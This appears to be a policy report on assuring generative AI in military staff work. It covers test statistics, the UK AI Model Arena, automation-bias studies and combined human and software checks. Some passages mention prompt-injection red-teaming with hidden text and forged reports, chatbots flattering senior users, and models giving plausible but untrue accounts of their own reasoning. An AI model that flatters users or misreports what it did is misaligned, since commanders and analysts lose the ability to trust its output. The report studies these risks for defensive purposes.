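All of these controls need testing together, under defined conditions, before a staff relies on them. The conditions for which an AI system was designed and tested are called its operational design domain. For the river summaries, the domain might be typed English patrol reports of up to two pages, from the brigade's own units, used for a daily summary that an analyst checks. Captured documents and courses of action would fall outside it. An officer can leave this domain with one sentence in the chat window, so the software should warn the user or refuse when it can detect the change.

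Testers then need independent data, meaning examples that neither the developers nor the model saw beforehand. A model that met the test reports in training may simply remember the answers. The number of examples matters too. If a tool makes no serious errors in 200 summaries, the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the p that solves:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1.5%

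A headquarters that produces 100 summaries a day could therefore still see one or two serious errors daily after a perfect test.

That calculation assumes that future reports resemble the test reports. Adversarial testing covers cases where somebody deliberately makes them different. Testers play the enemy and try to make the system fail, using hidden text, forged reports or misleading questions. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with its own protective software in place, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result is impressive, but the same formula would still allow a success rate of up to 2.3 percent, and it assumes that attackers choose their methods at random, which they don't. A headquarters that puts different software around the model can't assume that it gets the same protection.

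### Cards, monitoring and retesting

Suppliers publish some of their own test results. A model card describes a model's purpose, performance and known limits, and a system card also covers the safeguards around it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on hallucinations, hidden instructions and evaluations by outside organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute. A buyer can use the card to decide what to test first, but it can't replace a test on staff work. Its section on hallucinations is only about a page long, and OpenAI warned in a later clarification that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

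A headquarters has to keep measuring the model's accuracy after release because conditions change. For example, patrols may adopt a new report format, or the war may move to an area where place names are written in another alphabet. A practical approach is to track the share of the model's statements that analysts correct each week and to check a random sample more thoroughly, since analysts correct only the errors they notice.

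Suppliers change the model too, and a model that is better overall can be worse at a particular task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that in long conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 handled requests about biological weapons more safely than its predecessor but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic also temporarily widened the margin of its cyber safeguards while it worked on reducing false alarms. A change like that could block a military cyber staff's legitimate work even if the model were just as capable.

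The headquarters should therefore keep the old version running, where the contract allows it, until the new one has passed the same tests. It should compare which reports each version gets wrong, as well as how many. Suppose the old version left an important caveat out of six summaries in 200 and the new one leaves it out of four. If the old version handled all four of those reports correctly, the new one makes fewer mistakes, but analysts will be watching for the wrong ones.

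### The AI Model Arena and the state of British assurance

The UK's Defence AI Centre has built a shared platform, the AI Model Arena, for the early part of this testing. It went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. Suppliers submit models, and the platform measures their performance, reliability, robustness and security on defence tasks. The Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* (2025) says the platform can assess up to 100 models at once. The ministry developed it with a government investment fund and the British AI company Advai.

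The Arena should help buyers who would otherwise have to compare suppliers' advertisements, but it is a way to choose candidates, not a final approval. The ministry's announcement describes "more comprehensive testing" before deployment, but also predicts that the platform will ultimately deliver the same insight as more intensive reviews in much less time. At least for staff work, the description is easier to believe than the prediction.

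The Arena best suits tasks that a program can score, as a competition in September 2026 shows. Stotles' *UK4 Notice* describes a £2.5 million contest for software that detects military objects in images. A Ministry of Defence tender notice (2026) for a competition that month sets a three-day gap between the first and second stages, which is realistic if a program can score the entries.

AI assurance across British defence is less advanced. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Alan Turing Institute, drew on published guidance and 15 interviews with officials and suppliers. Interviewees saw "pockets of excellence" in defence's general testing of technology but called its AI assurance "nascent" and "not mature". Defence lacked technical staff, secure computers and suitable data. One interviewee said colleagues regarded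 assurance as standing still and thinking about the problem, and valued it less than delivery.

The intelligence agencies were further ahead. GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, has released Bailo, a tool that stores models with their cards and puts each card through a technical review and a policy review. Defence relies more on outside companies, which have a conflict of interest when they test their own products. One official favoured having the government set the standard, companies test against it, and the government or an independent tester then confirm the result.

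Outsourcing can also limit how much a government sees of an AI system's design and development, a longer-standing problem that Powell and Oswald (2024) raised in *AI Assurance for UK National Security*. The framework that followed calls for suppliers to document their systems for national security customers before deployment (The Alan Turing Institute, *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*).

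Karner and colleagues finished their interviews in October 2025, before the Arena opened, and the 15 people they interviewed can't represent the whole of defence. Some interviewees also worked for companies that may gain from a larger assurance market. But the officials had little to gain from calling their own organisation immature, so that finding is fairly credible. Karner and colleagues also note that a model is difficult to test when it is part of a larger system, which will limit the Arena even after its launch. For example, a summarising tool's errors depend on the search software, the documents and the analyst as well as the model.

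### Why staff work is harder to test than image recognition

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. Testers can collect 10,000 photographs, have experts label each one "bridging truck" or "other vehicle", and use a program to count how often the classifier misses a bridging truck or raises a false alarm. Such tests can mislead, for instance if every photograph shows clean trucks in summer and the real ones are muddy and under nets. But testers know the right answer for each photograph, and they can add photographs of muddy trucks to the test.

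A mission analysis has no single right answer. Two good briefs can organise the problem differently, and qualified judges disagree about what a brief has achieved, as the planners who graded MA-Bench did. Mistakes also vary greatly in importance, so a count of them means little. The worst fault may be an omission, which a tester can mark only after working out everything a good brief should contain.

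The range of uses also makes testing difficult. Suppose a headquarters wants to test one model on six staff tasks with five types of document in four languages, which makes 120 combinations. At 200 examples each and 20 minutes to grade an answer, the test would take 8,000 hours, or more than four years of one officer's work, and the supplier would have replaced the model long before the test ended. Another model could do the grading, but it might share the errors of the model under test. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated models weaker than themselves because of shared errors.

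The most practical answer is to test narrower tools. Extracting the time, place and number of vehicles from a patrol report is almost as easy to score as recognizing objects in a photograph, because each field has a right answer. A headquarters can therefore collect good evidence on that task with fairly little effort. For open-ended work, such as deciding what the vehicles' presence means, it can use the same model only to offer suggestions to officers who could do the analysis themselves.

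## How well people check AI output, and what training and culture change

A headquarters that uses a model for suggestions depends on its officers to notice the bad ones. How well people do this varies a great deal with the task, the person and how much work a check takes.

### Relying on a model too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it leaves out. Psychologists call the first an error of commission, as when a planner copies a model's claim about a bridge that doesn't exist. They call the second an error of omission, as when a planner reads an accurate draft that never mentions a bridge's 40-tonne limit and doesn't think to ask about bridges.

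*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who drew on research in aviation, medicine and the armed forces and explained the bias by how people divide their attention. People skip independent checks most when they have a lot else to think about, which isn't the same as laziness. A conscientious officer with four reports to finish is also at risk, and an order to try harder may not help much.

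Nor is every unchecked line a sign of bias. A check is worth making when:

P(error) × P(the check finds it) × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose a tool gets 3 percent of lines wrong, and a two-minute check of a line finds any error. If an error in a newsletter takes ten minutes to correct, checking a line takes two minutes and saves an average of 0.3 minutes. An officer who skips that check has calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how well the tool performs at the task. The same officer would be wrong to skip checking the line about the bridging company, because an error there could send the reserve to the wrong place.

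People can also reject good output, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

### The aircraft experiments

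The largest study of automation bias in a national security task predates most military use of language models. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Most then received randomly right or wrong advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

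People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent of the time for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, but changing an answer is not an error when the advice is right. People who got every practice question wrong also changed their answers more often than people who got them all right, which is sensible because they had more to gain from advice.

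Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. The team used a statistical model to estimate that, when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent.

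The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser that had "undergone extensive testing" as for one still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction. People with calibrated trust should respond as the cadets did. Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice questions right, compared with 52 percent for the public, which is about chance. The gap in automation bias remained after the team adjusted for this. The cadets took part three years later, though, when many more people had seen a chatbot make a mistake.

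Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure is doubtful. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The cadets had about 519 of the easier trials with AI advice, according to the paper's totals, and the analysis covers 516. The analysis therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a correct answer and the cadet had no reason to change it.

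### Professionals who read a model's text

A German experiment used a task closer to reading an intelligence summary than identifying aircraft is. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, gave 29 soldiers 30 minutes to analyse the 2017 poison gas attack at Khan Shaykhun in Syria, using 50 news articles. Fourteen had a tool, based largely on a language model, that answered questions with references and summarised the articles.

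The soldiers with the tool averaged 18.2 points and those without it 11.5, scored against the answers of experienced analysts who had no time limit. The tool clearly helped on short factual questions but made no significant difference on questions that required an argument from conflicting accounts. The soldiers who used it were no more confident in their judgements than the others, which is mildly reassuring. Three of them also noticed a blatant error, people labelled as places, and stopped using the feature that made it. The team planted no subtle errors, so the experiment didn't measure how many of those the soldiers would have caught. One member of the team works for the German AI company Aleph Alpha.

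Medical researchers have tested how well doctors check AI output by planting errors in it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with ChatGPT's suggestions available. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. For half the doctors, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the rest, after statistical adjustment. If the loss came entirely from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 28 points in those cases.

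*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70 percent of the doctors it covers chose to consult ChatGPT. Like staff officers, they read fluent text, weighed it against other evidence and had a deadline. There seems to be no public experiment that plants errors in a model's draft and counts how many of them military staff officers catch.

Some evidence suggests that laboratory studies exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies showing the bias had used online workers with no stake in the task. When experts did realistic work, the bias was much weaker or absent. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no sign in doctors' notes that the doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. The trial in Pakistan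 used experts, but the patients were fictitious, so a mistake couldn't hurt anyone.

### What makes missed errors more or less common

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was AI advice. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

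Beginners also have the most to gain from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved less-experienced doctors' diagnoses but not specialists', and much of the benefit disappeared when the suggestions were biased. In a headquarters too, the officers a model helps most are often the least able to catch its mistakes.

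The evidence on training is thinner. In the trial in Pakistan, AI errors misled doctors even after 20 hours' training, but there was no untrained group, so the training may still have helped. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 trained doctors in which case-specific warnings did help. Half of the doctors saw ChatGPT's general accuracy score and a traffic light for each suggestion, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. However, the errors were planted, and other models can probably detect those more easily than natural errors, which they may make themselves.

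Time pressure seems to increase the size of errors more reliably than their frequency. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct first estimate about 7 percent of the time. A time limit didn't raise that rate, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

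Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave members of the public reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that was sometimes deliberately wrong. Compared with people working unaided, participants were 25 percentage points more accurate when the chatbot was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). The effect persisted under a 30-second limit. It also persisted with a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback on each answer, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Unlike the German soldiers, people who used the chatbot were more confident, even after errors.

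According to the research that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews, a model's explanations of its output can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the relevant line of a patrol's message should therefore help an analyst more than a paragraph of reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took a little extra work.

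A more accurate tool can also make its users worse at checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found significantly more automation bias among people whose software was always highly accurate than among people whose software varied in accuracy. In a hypothetical case, a tool gets 10 percent of lines wrong and analysts miss 30 percent of the errors, so 3 percent of lines reach the commander wrong. Its replacement gets only 2 percent wrong, but the analysts see so few errors that they now miss 80 percent of them. The share of lines that reach the commander wrong falls only to 1.6 percent, a drop of less than half, even though the tool's own error rate fell to a fifth of what it was.

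### What the Marine Corps exercises showed

At the US Marine Corps Command and Staff College, a few students used a language model in four planning exercises during the 2024–25 academic year. In *Human-Machine Planning* (2025), Chapa and Cantu, a teacher and a graduate of the college, drew four lessons from the results.

Students used the model most in mission analysis, when a team is still widening its range of ideas, and less as the plan took shape. They also used it more outside their own specialty. An artillery officer who had to act as a supply planner was much keener to use it than he was in his own field. Many students were enthusiastic at first but became frustrated because they had too little experience to get useful output. Teams also often asked one another instead of the model.

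Chapa and Cantu recommend writing prompt templates in advance, training a few members of each team to coach the others, and setting points at which the team must compare its analysis with the model's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people over-rely on AI less if they decide before seeing its recommendation, so the team should write its own analysis first.

These lessons come from surveys and usage records, and mainly concern how to get officers to use the model well. Chapa and Cantu didn't measure errors. The second lesson is worrying for checking, because an artillery officer is unlikely to notice a wrong fuel figure. The fourth may help with checking. Chapa and Cantu treat conversation between colleagues as an obstacle to adoption, but a colleague who knows supply is also the person most likely to spot the wrong figure.

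*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a test at the US Army's staff college in which two students with AI agents completed a mission analysis in two hours. The same analysis took 14 students about five hours. The AI version had clearer problem and mission statements but lacked risk assessments because of a gap in the students' instructions to the agents. The test suggests that a smaller team is more likely to miss such an omission because fewer people are there to notice it.

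### What special operations leaders said

In May 2026, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was pushing for rapid adoption of AI, several special operations leaders spoke publicly about the technology. Admiral Bradley said troops "have to be very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of force, according to AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). The special operations command's top enlisted official, Andrew Krogman, wanted AI to take over administrative work, and its head of acquisition, Melissa Johnson, spoke of "mundane tasks". In the remarks AP quotes, the leaders' caution was about which jobs to give AI, and none of them asked for a slower pace.

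Even routine AI work can be hard to check. Lieutenant General Michael Conley told Congress that his troops had used AI to convert top secret intelligence to the secret level within seconds, so that drone operators could see it. The operators presumably couldn't open the original, so they would have had no way to notice a missing caveat. The same spring, an analyst at a special operations command used a chatbot to write the false report about the Chinese ship.

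Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon is taking steps to keep AI users sharp, or even monitoring how AI affects their judgement. A former senior military official suggested that the urgency of deployment might be the reason.

### Cultural controls and the evidence for them

Cultural controls are safeguards that rely on people's training, habits and incentives. Most that a headquarters could adopt are cheap, but few have been properly tested.

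| Control | What a headquarters could do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the tool's failures | Have analysts review drafts with planted errors, then show them what they missed | Partly tested: trained doctors still followed planted errors, but the trial had no untrained group |
| Freedom to challenge | Ask the most junior analyst for objections before anyone senior speaks | No direct test with AI output |
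| A named reader of the sources | Have one person sign for each decisive claim and list the passages they opened | No direct test in staff work |
| Practice without the tool | Write one summary a week by hand | Effect on skills untested; deciding before seeing the AI's answer has reduced over-reliance |
| No reward for volume alone | Judge analysts on errors caught and useful warnings as well as reports issued | Untested in a staff; a small bonus and feedback did not remove over-reliance on puzzles |

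Planted errors are the easiest of these to measure. An instructor could hand out 20 drafts, ten of them with one error each, and record how many errors each analyst finds. The instructor also has to count the sound drafts each analyst rejects, because an analyst who distrusts every draft will catch every error but won't help the commander. Exercises are a good place to run this test. In *Iterate to Innovate* (2023), Major James Taylor of the British Army argued that headquarters should train with unfinished AI tools and that staff officers must accept that they are using a flawed system.

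Getting staff to challenge AI output is harder. In Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026), the retired Army pilot Crispin Burke recalls a senior leader saying that people become less honest with you as you rise in rank. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so a general can now get flattery from software as well as staff. Burke quotes the top US Army officer in Korea as saying, "Chat and I are really close lately". A captain who doubts a draft that such a general likes would have to contradict both the general and the chatbot.

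Assigning a named reader addresses a different problem, since everyone who receives a report can otherwise assume that someone else has checked it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, which indirectly supports naming a reader. But the reader's signature soon becomes a formality if they have 100 reports to get through. Pressure to produce more also grows during a war. The former official who spoke to Defense One said that after about two weeks of any conflict, commanders start demanding more targets and asking how fast the staff can generate them.

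### Whether a human check means anything

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argues that keeping a human in the loop is "not always a meaningful mitigation". When a model bases a conclusion on thousands of data points, she says, nobody can go through them all to find out whether it is wrong. Reading 5,000 reports at a minute each, for example, would take 83 hours, which would remove most of the reason for using the model.

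One reply is that the staff needs to check only the claims on which the decision depends. For each line, an officer can ask whether the commander would choose differently if it were false. In the river summary, the trucks' cargo would need checking, but the exact minute of the sighting probably wouldn't. Checking three claims takes six minutes, compared with 40 minutes for all 20. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) found that a quarter of the users surveyed said they already checked a model's output according to how much harm an error could do, while 11 percent said they never checked.

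This works well for a false claim with a few identifiable sources, but it does little to catch omissions. A second officer could search the sources for evidence against the main conclusion before reading the draft, but that takes so long that a headquarters could do it only for its biggest decisions. Someone also has to repeat the test whenever a planner uses an old line of background for a new purpose.

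For a conclusion that draws on thousands of records, the staff can check a random sample. If the model misread 5 percent of the records, the chance of finding at least one misreading among 60 is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

A sample like this reveals widespread misreading but will probably miss a single crucial record.

Human staffs have never read everything, and the German experts took nearly four hours over 50 articles. But a commander can ask an analyst which reports she set aside and why, and she can answer from memory. A model asked the same question may simply produce a plausible answer, whether or not it matches what the model did.

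Khlaaf's objection is hardest to answer for sentiment analysis, one of her own examples, in which software judges people's mood from what they publish. No single post decides the result, so there is no decisive claim to trace, and even people struggle to judge mood from media alone. A staff could reasonably use the output to choose which town a patrol should visit to talk to people, but shouldn't record it in the mission analysis as a fact about what those people think.

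## Why technical and cultural controls are combined, and when the combination fails

Software can compare every line of a draft with its source, but it can't tell which lines matter most to the commander. An officer can judge that but has time to check only some of the lines. Several military writers have concluded that armed forces need both technical and cultural controls.

In October 2025, Manish Tayal, a Royal Navy medical officer, called for a "dual-pronged approach to information integrity and assurance" in Wavell Room's *Bullshit & Botshit*. Tayal compares two sources of confident falsehood: chatbots, which produce plausible text whether or not it is true, and junior officers, who may leave awkward facts out of a brief for fear of seeming negative. The results look alike but need different remedies, since checking citations won't make officers more willing to contradict their superiors,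 and a model can't be given moral courage. Tayal wants staff to verify AI output rigorously and to feel free to challenge their superiors, and expects procedures to fail without that freedom.

While researching the article, Tayal asked a leading model for academic references, and every one was false. This is a good argument for verification but provides little evidence about culture, because one person found the problem with a search engine and no superior obstructed the check.

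Other proposals also combine technical and cultural controls. Lieutenant-Colonel Neil Rodriguez (2024), in *Ensuring the Responsible Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recommended that the Canadian forces adopt rigorous testing standards and teach critical thinking about AI output. An article in War on the Rocks compares military AI to a car, which needs both a safety inspection and a licensed driver. Breaking Defense's *‘Distrust and verify’* (2025) describes US Marine Corps guidance that calls for users to be wary and task forces to evaluate the tools. Kwik (2025), in *Digital Yes‐Men*, treats military AI's tendency to agree with its users as a technical, organisational and operational problem.

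Tayal and Rodriguez offer no trial results, so their case rests on reasoning. It depends on four premises:

- Each kind of control catches errors that the other misses.
- The two kinds of control fail largely independently.
- Staffs have time to apply both.
- Someone acts on the warnings.

### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose a brief contains 40 statements, each with a 2 percent chance of being wrong. (All the rates in this example are invented.) If the errors are independent, the chance that the brief contains at least one is:

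1 − (1 − 0.02)⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

A check that catches 80 percent of errors cuts each statement's chance of being wrong to 0.4 percent, and the brief's chance of containing an error to about 15 percent. A second, independent check of the same quality catches 80 percent of what is left:

1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.2)⁴⁰ ≈ 3%

If the second check misses exactly the same errors as the first, 15 percent of briefs still contain an error. Each check would score 80 percent when tested separately, but those scores would not show whether the pair leaves an error in 3 percent of briefs or 15 percent.

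The calculation also assumes that errors in different statements are independent. However, a model may misread one patrol report and use it in ten statements. If errors cluster in this way, fewer briefs will contain errors than calculated, but a brief with errors may contain ten that all support the same wrong conclusion.

### Whether people catch what a model gets wrong

Some evidence from medicine suggests that people and models make different mistakes. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, when a language model failed to list the correct diagnosis, individual doctors listed it in 30 to 38 percent of cases, depending on the model.

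Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) got a similar figure from a broader test in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They gave GPT-5-mini and more than 420 members of the public questions on general knowledge, long documents and deception. The model got about 31 percent of the questions wrong. On 8.9 percent of all the questions, the model was wrong and the people were right, so the people would have caught roughly 29 percent of its errors. Because they answered half of all the questions correctly, they would have caught about half of its errors if the two sets of mistakes had been independent. But many of the questions the model got wrong were hard for people too.

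In the invented brief, a second check that caught only 30 percent of the remaining errors would cut the chance of an error from 15 percent to about 11 percent. An officer should often catch more, because with the patrol's message open he or she only has to compare two texts, whereas the people in these studies worked out answers for themselves. Their task was closer to the harder job of judging whether an inference is sound.

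Using both people and software can still help if people are given the right cases to check. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI system checked 1,918 sentences written by Gemini and judged 87.7 percent of them correctly. People who rated the same sentences were less accurate overall. But when the team replaced the system's ratings with people's on the 280 sentences where the system was least confident, accuracy rose to 89.3 percent. It reached 91.3 percent when the replacement ratings came from people who could also see the system's web searches and the quotations it had found, but not its verdict.

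Showing people the system's reasoning along with its verdict made them less accurate whenever the system was wrong. The searches and quotations, which had helped at first, no longer improved accuracy once participants had practice, and the fullest version of the system's output made them less accurate than they were without help. A headquarters that finds a good combination therefore has to retest it as its staff become more skilled.

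Xu and colleagues also used people's answers where the model was unsure, but gained only 0.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in their study. Their model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which answers needed a person.

### Why both checks can miss the same error

The simplest reason the combination fails is that both controls rely on the same source. If a target list is based on an outdated survey, software and a careful officer who check the list against that survey will both find a match and miss the error.

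*Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) tested a version of this problem with AI assistants and AI verifiers. Each tool response had two versions, one of which left out disclosures about the result. In one example, a tool reported finding 20 documents from 1920, and the verifier wrongly accepted an answer based on that report. When verifiers received the fuller versions, they reversed their judgements in most cases. They could find the errors, but the shorter versions left out the evidence they needed. An officer who reads the same shortened output also lacks that evidence.

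An enemy can also make controls fail together on purpose. Someone who knows that a headquarters checks photographs with software and then shows them to an analyst will keep improving a fake until it passes both. Failure rates measured on accidental errors are a poor guide to how often such fakes get through.

A polished draft can mislead both a hurried reader and a model given only the draft. *LAAF* (2026), which proposes a framework for accountability in AI applications, cites repeated warnings that human review becomes a formality when reviewers have too much to do or the output reads well enough. It adds that most independent evaluations of such review have used simulated conditions.

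The technical safeguard itself can also weaken the human one. Suppose officers working alone catch 80 percent of errors, which leaves an error in 15 percent of briefs. The headquarters then adds software that catches half of all errors and marks the remaining lines "verified". The officers relax and catch only 40 percent of what remains:

1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.6)⁴⁰ ≈ 21%

The two controls together now do worse than the officers did alone. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written course materials at a university, describes how such a label can remain after the checking behind it has lapsed. Students trusted a "verified" label because it pointed to a tutor they knew. The label would have looked the same if the tutor had begun to skim, which becomes more tempting as the amount of material grows. The study's remedy is to record who checked what, and when.

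A headquarters can measure how often its own controls fail together. It could plant 50 errors in old briefs, then have the checking software and officers each review them, without showing the officers the software's results. If each misses ten errors and the failures are independent, both should miss about two of the same errors. If both miss the same eight, the officers would catch only two of the ten errors the software misses. Hossain and colleagues recommend a similar approach for panels of AI judges, using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes the judges share.

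Errors planted to test the controls should include outdated sources and missing facts, because misspelled unit names alone would make both controls look better than they are. Officers can also make their check more independent by using different evidence.

### Whether anyone acts on a warning

Software that detects errors is useless if staff ignore its warnings, and they learn to ignore them when many are false. Suppose the software catches 80 percent of errors in the 40-statement brief but also flags 5 percent of the sound statements. The average brief has 0.8 errors, so the software flags 0.64 real errors and about two sound statements, which means about three warnings in four are false. An officer who dismisses every warning will usually be right, but will let through every error the software caught.

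Someone also needs the authority to stop a product. *LAAF* calls for a formal right to refuse or change an AI output, and for named people who must respond to a warning within a set time. It notes that such rights depend on an institution's willingness to accept the consequences of an override. Those consequences grow as an operation proceeds. It is harder to tell a general to recall aircraft than to tell an analyst to redo a report, which is another reason to check early.

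Culture probably matters most at this point. Better software would have done little to prevent the failures Tayal cites from the British inquiry into the Iraq war, which found that officials had presented judgements with unjustified certainty and that nobody had challenged those judgements when they should have.

### The cost in speed, and a brigade that paid it

Armed forces adopted generative AI largely to save time, and every check uses up some of the time saved. At two minutes per statement, checking all 40 statements in the brief takes 80 minutes, which may be more time than using the model saved.

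The people who most want to save time may also be the least inclined to check AI output. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people briefly tried an AI system for reviewing research literature. Twenty-two of them rated their trust in its unchecked output at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who expected to save more time tended to trust it more, though the correlation was modest (0.30).

The best military evidence on this objection comes from three US Army captains, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute. They served on a brigade staff in the 101st Airborne Division during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. In one planning cycle, the lead plans officer talked through a defensive operation at a map for 20 minutes, and half an hour later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the order. The staff completed three brigade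 orders in about 23 hours each, which the captains say is much faster than most brigades at such exercises.

The drafts contained wrong unit names, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that coordinate a unit's advance) and invented control measures that sounded real. Some movement times were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The staff section heads caught these errors because they refused to treat AI output as already checked. The staff also did some work without AI, and the plans officer developed the courses of action by hand with the commander.

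This shows that a staff can check AI drafts and still work quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that the checking was good enough. The captains list the errors people caught but don't count the ones people missed. They were also describing their own brigade, in a training area with reliable connections and no classified data. They mainly recommend naming a validator for each class of product, keeping one authoritative version of the facts and controlling document versions. They think a brigade that adopts AI without these measures is worse off than one that doesn't adopt it. That is plausible, but they had no second brigade for comparison.

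The usual reply to the speed objection is that checks should match the consequences of an error, so that staff spend their time where a mistake would do harm. This seems right, and in the DeepMind study the combined method used people's ratings for only 15 percent of the sentences, which suggests how much time selection could save. But *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however competent they are. If a headquarters sends officers only the lines with low model confidence scores, they will never see the errors with high scores. Selecting by consequence is safer, because an officer can judge the consequences of an error without knowing how likely it is.

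### A meeting summary, a logistics estimate and a report that could lead to force

For a routine meeting summary, one person who attended can read the draft before it goes out, concentrating on decisions, names and deadlines. This takes perhaps five minutes. The reader's memory is independent of the transcript the model used and gives them a fair chance of noticing an omission. A second check would rarely be worth the time. But if the summary records something people will act on directly, such as a new limit on artillery fire, the staff should issue that as an order and check it like one.

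A logistics estimate needs software to do the arithmetic and a person who knows the unit to check it. If the reserve in the river case has 120 vehicles that travel 40 kilometres and burn an average of 2 litres per kilometre, an ordinary program multiplies these figures and gets 9,600 litres. An officer then confirms the three inputs. The officer should also look up how much fuel the reserve drew for its last move of similar length, which is a better check than repeating the multiplication by hand with the same figures. If the reserve drew 14,000 litres, the estimate has probably left out detours and engines idling in queues. The accuracy required depends on how much spare fuel the unit has, since an error of 1,000 litres hardly matters if it has 10,000 to spare.

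A report that could lead to the use of force justifies several checks, all finished before forces commit. In the ship case, a second person could have read the manifest and the intercepts before seeing the report's conclusion, a specialist in nuclear trade could have judged the inference, and another analyst could have looked for evidence against it. Each check would use different evidence or knowledge, so a single mistake would be less likely to affect all three. The decision to board should be checked as well as the report, because the report's writer may not know how others will use it.

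If these checks took three people three hours each, one ship would require nine hours of work, which is easily manageable. The 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war would require 9,000 hours, or 375 people checking around the clock. A military can do much of this work before a war starts, but old checks go out of date. For the remaining work, it has to find more checkers, strike fewer targets or accept more errors, even with faster software. When only one ship is involved, a commander who is short of time can often take a step that is easier to reverse, such as following the ship while the analysts finish.

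## The United Kingdom's rules for dependable AI in defence

Whether anyone makes such checks depends partly on the rules. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is the most detailed public set of military rules on AI. A Joint Service Publication (JSP) sets policy for the whole ministry, including the armed services. Part 1 is a directive of 209 numbered paragraphs that covers everything from robots to personnel software, and only a small part of it deals directly with staff work.

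The directive puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022:

- Human-centricity: the ministry must assess a system's good and bad effects on people.
- Responsibility: named humans must answer for what the system does.
- Understanding: the people who need to understand a system and its outputs must be able to.
- Bias and harm mitigation: those responsible must act early against unintended bias and harm.
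- Reliability: the system must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

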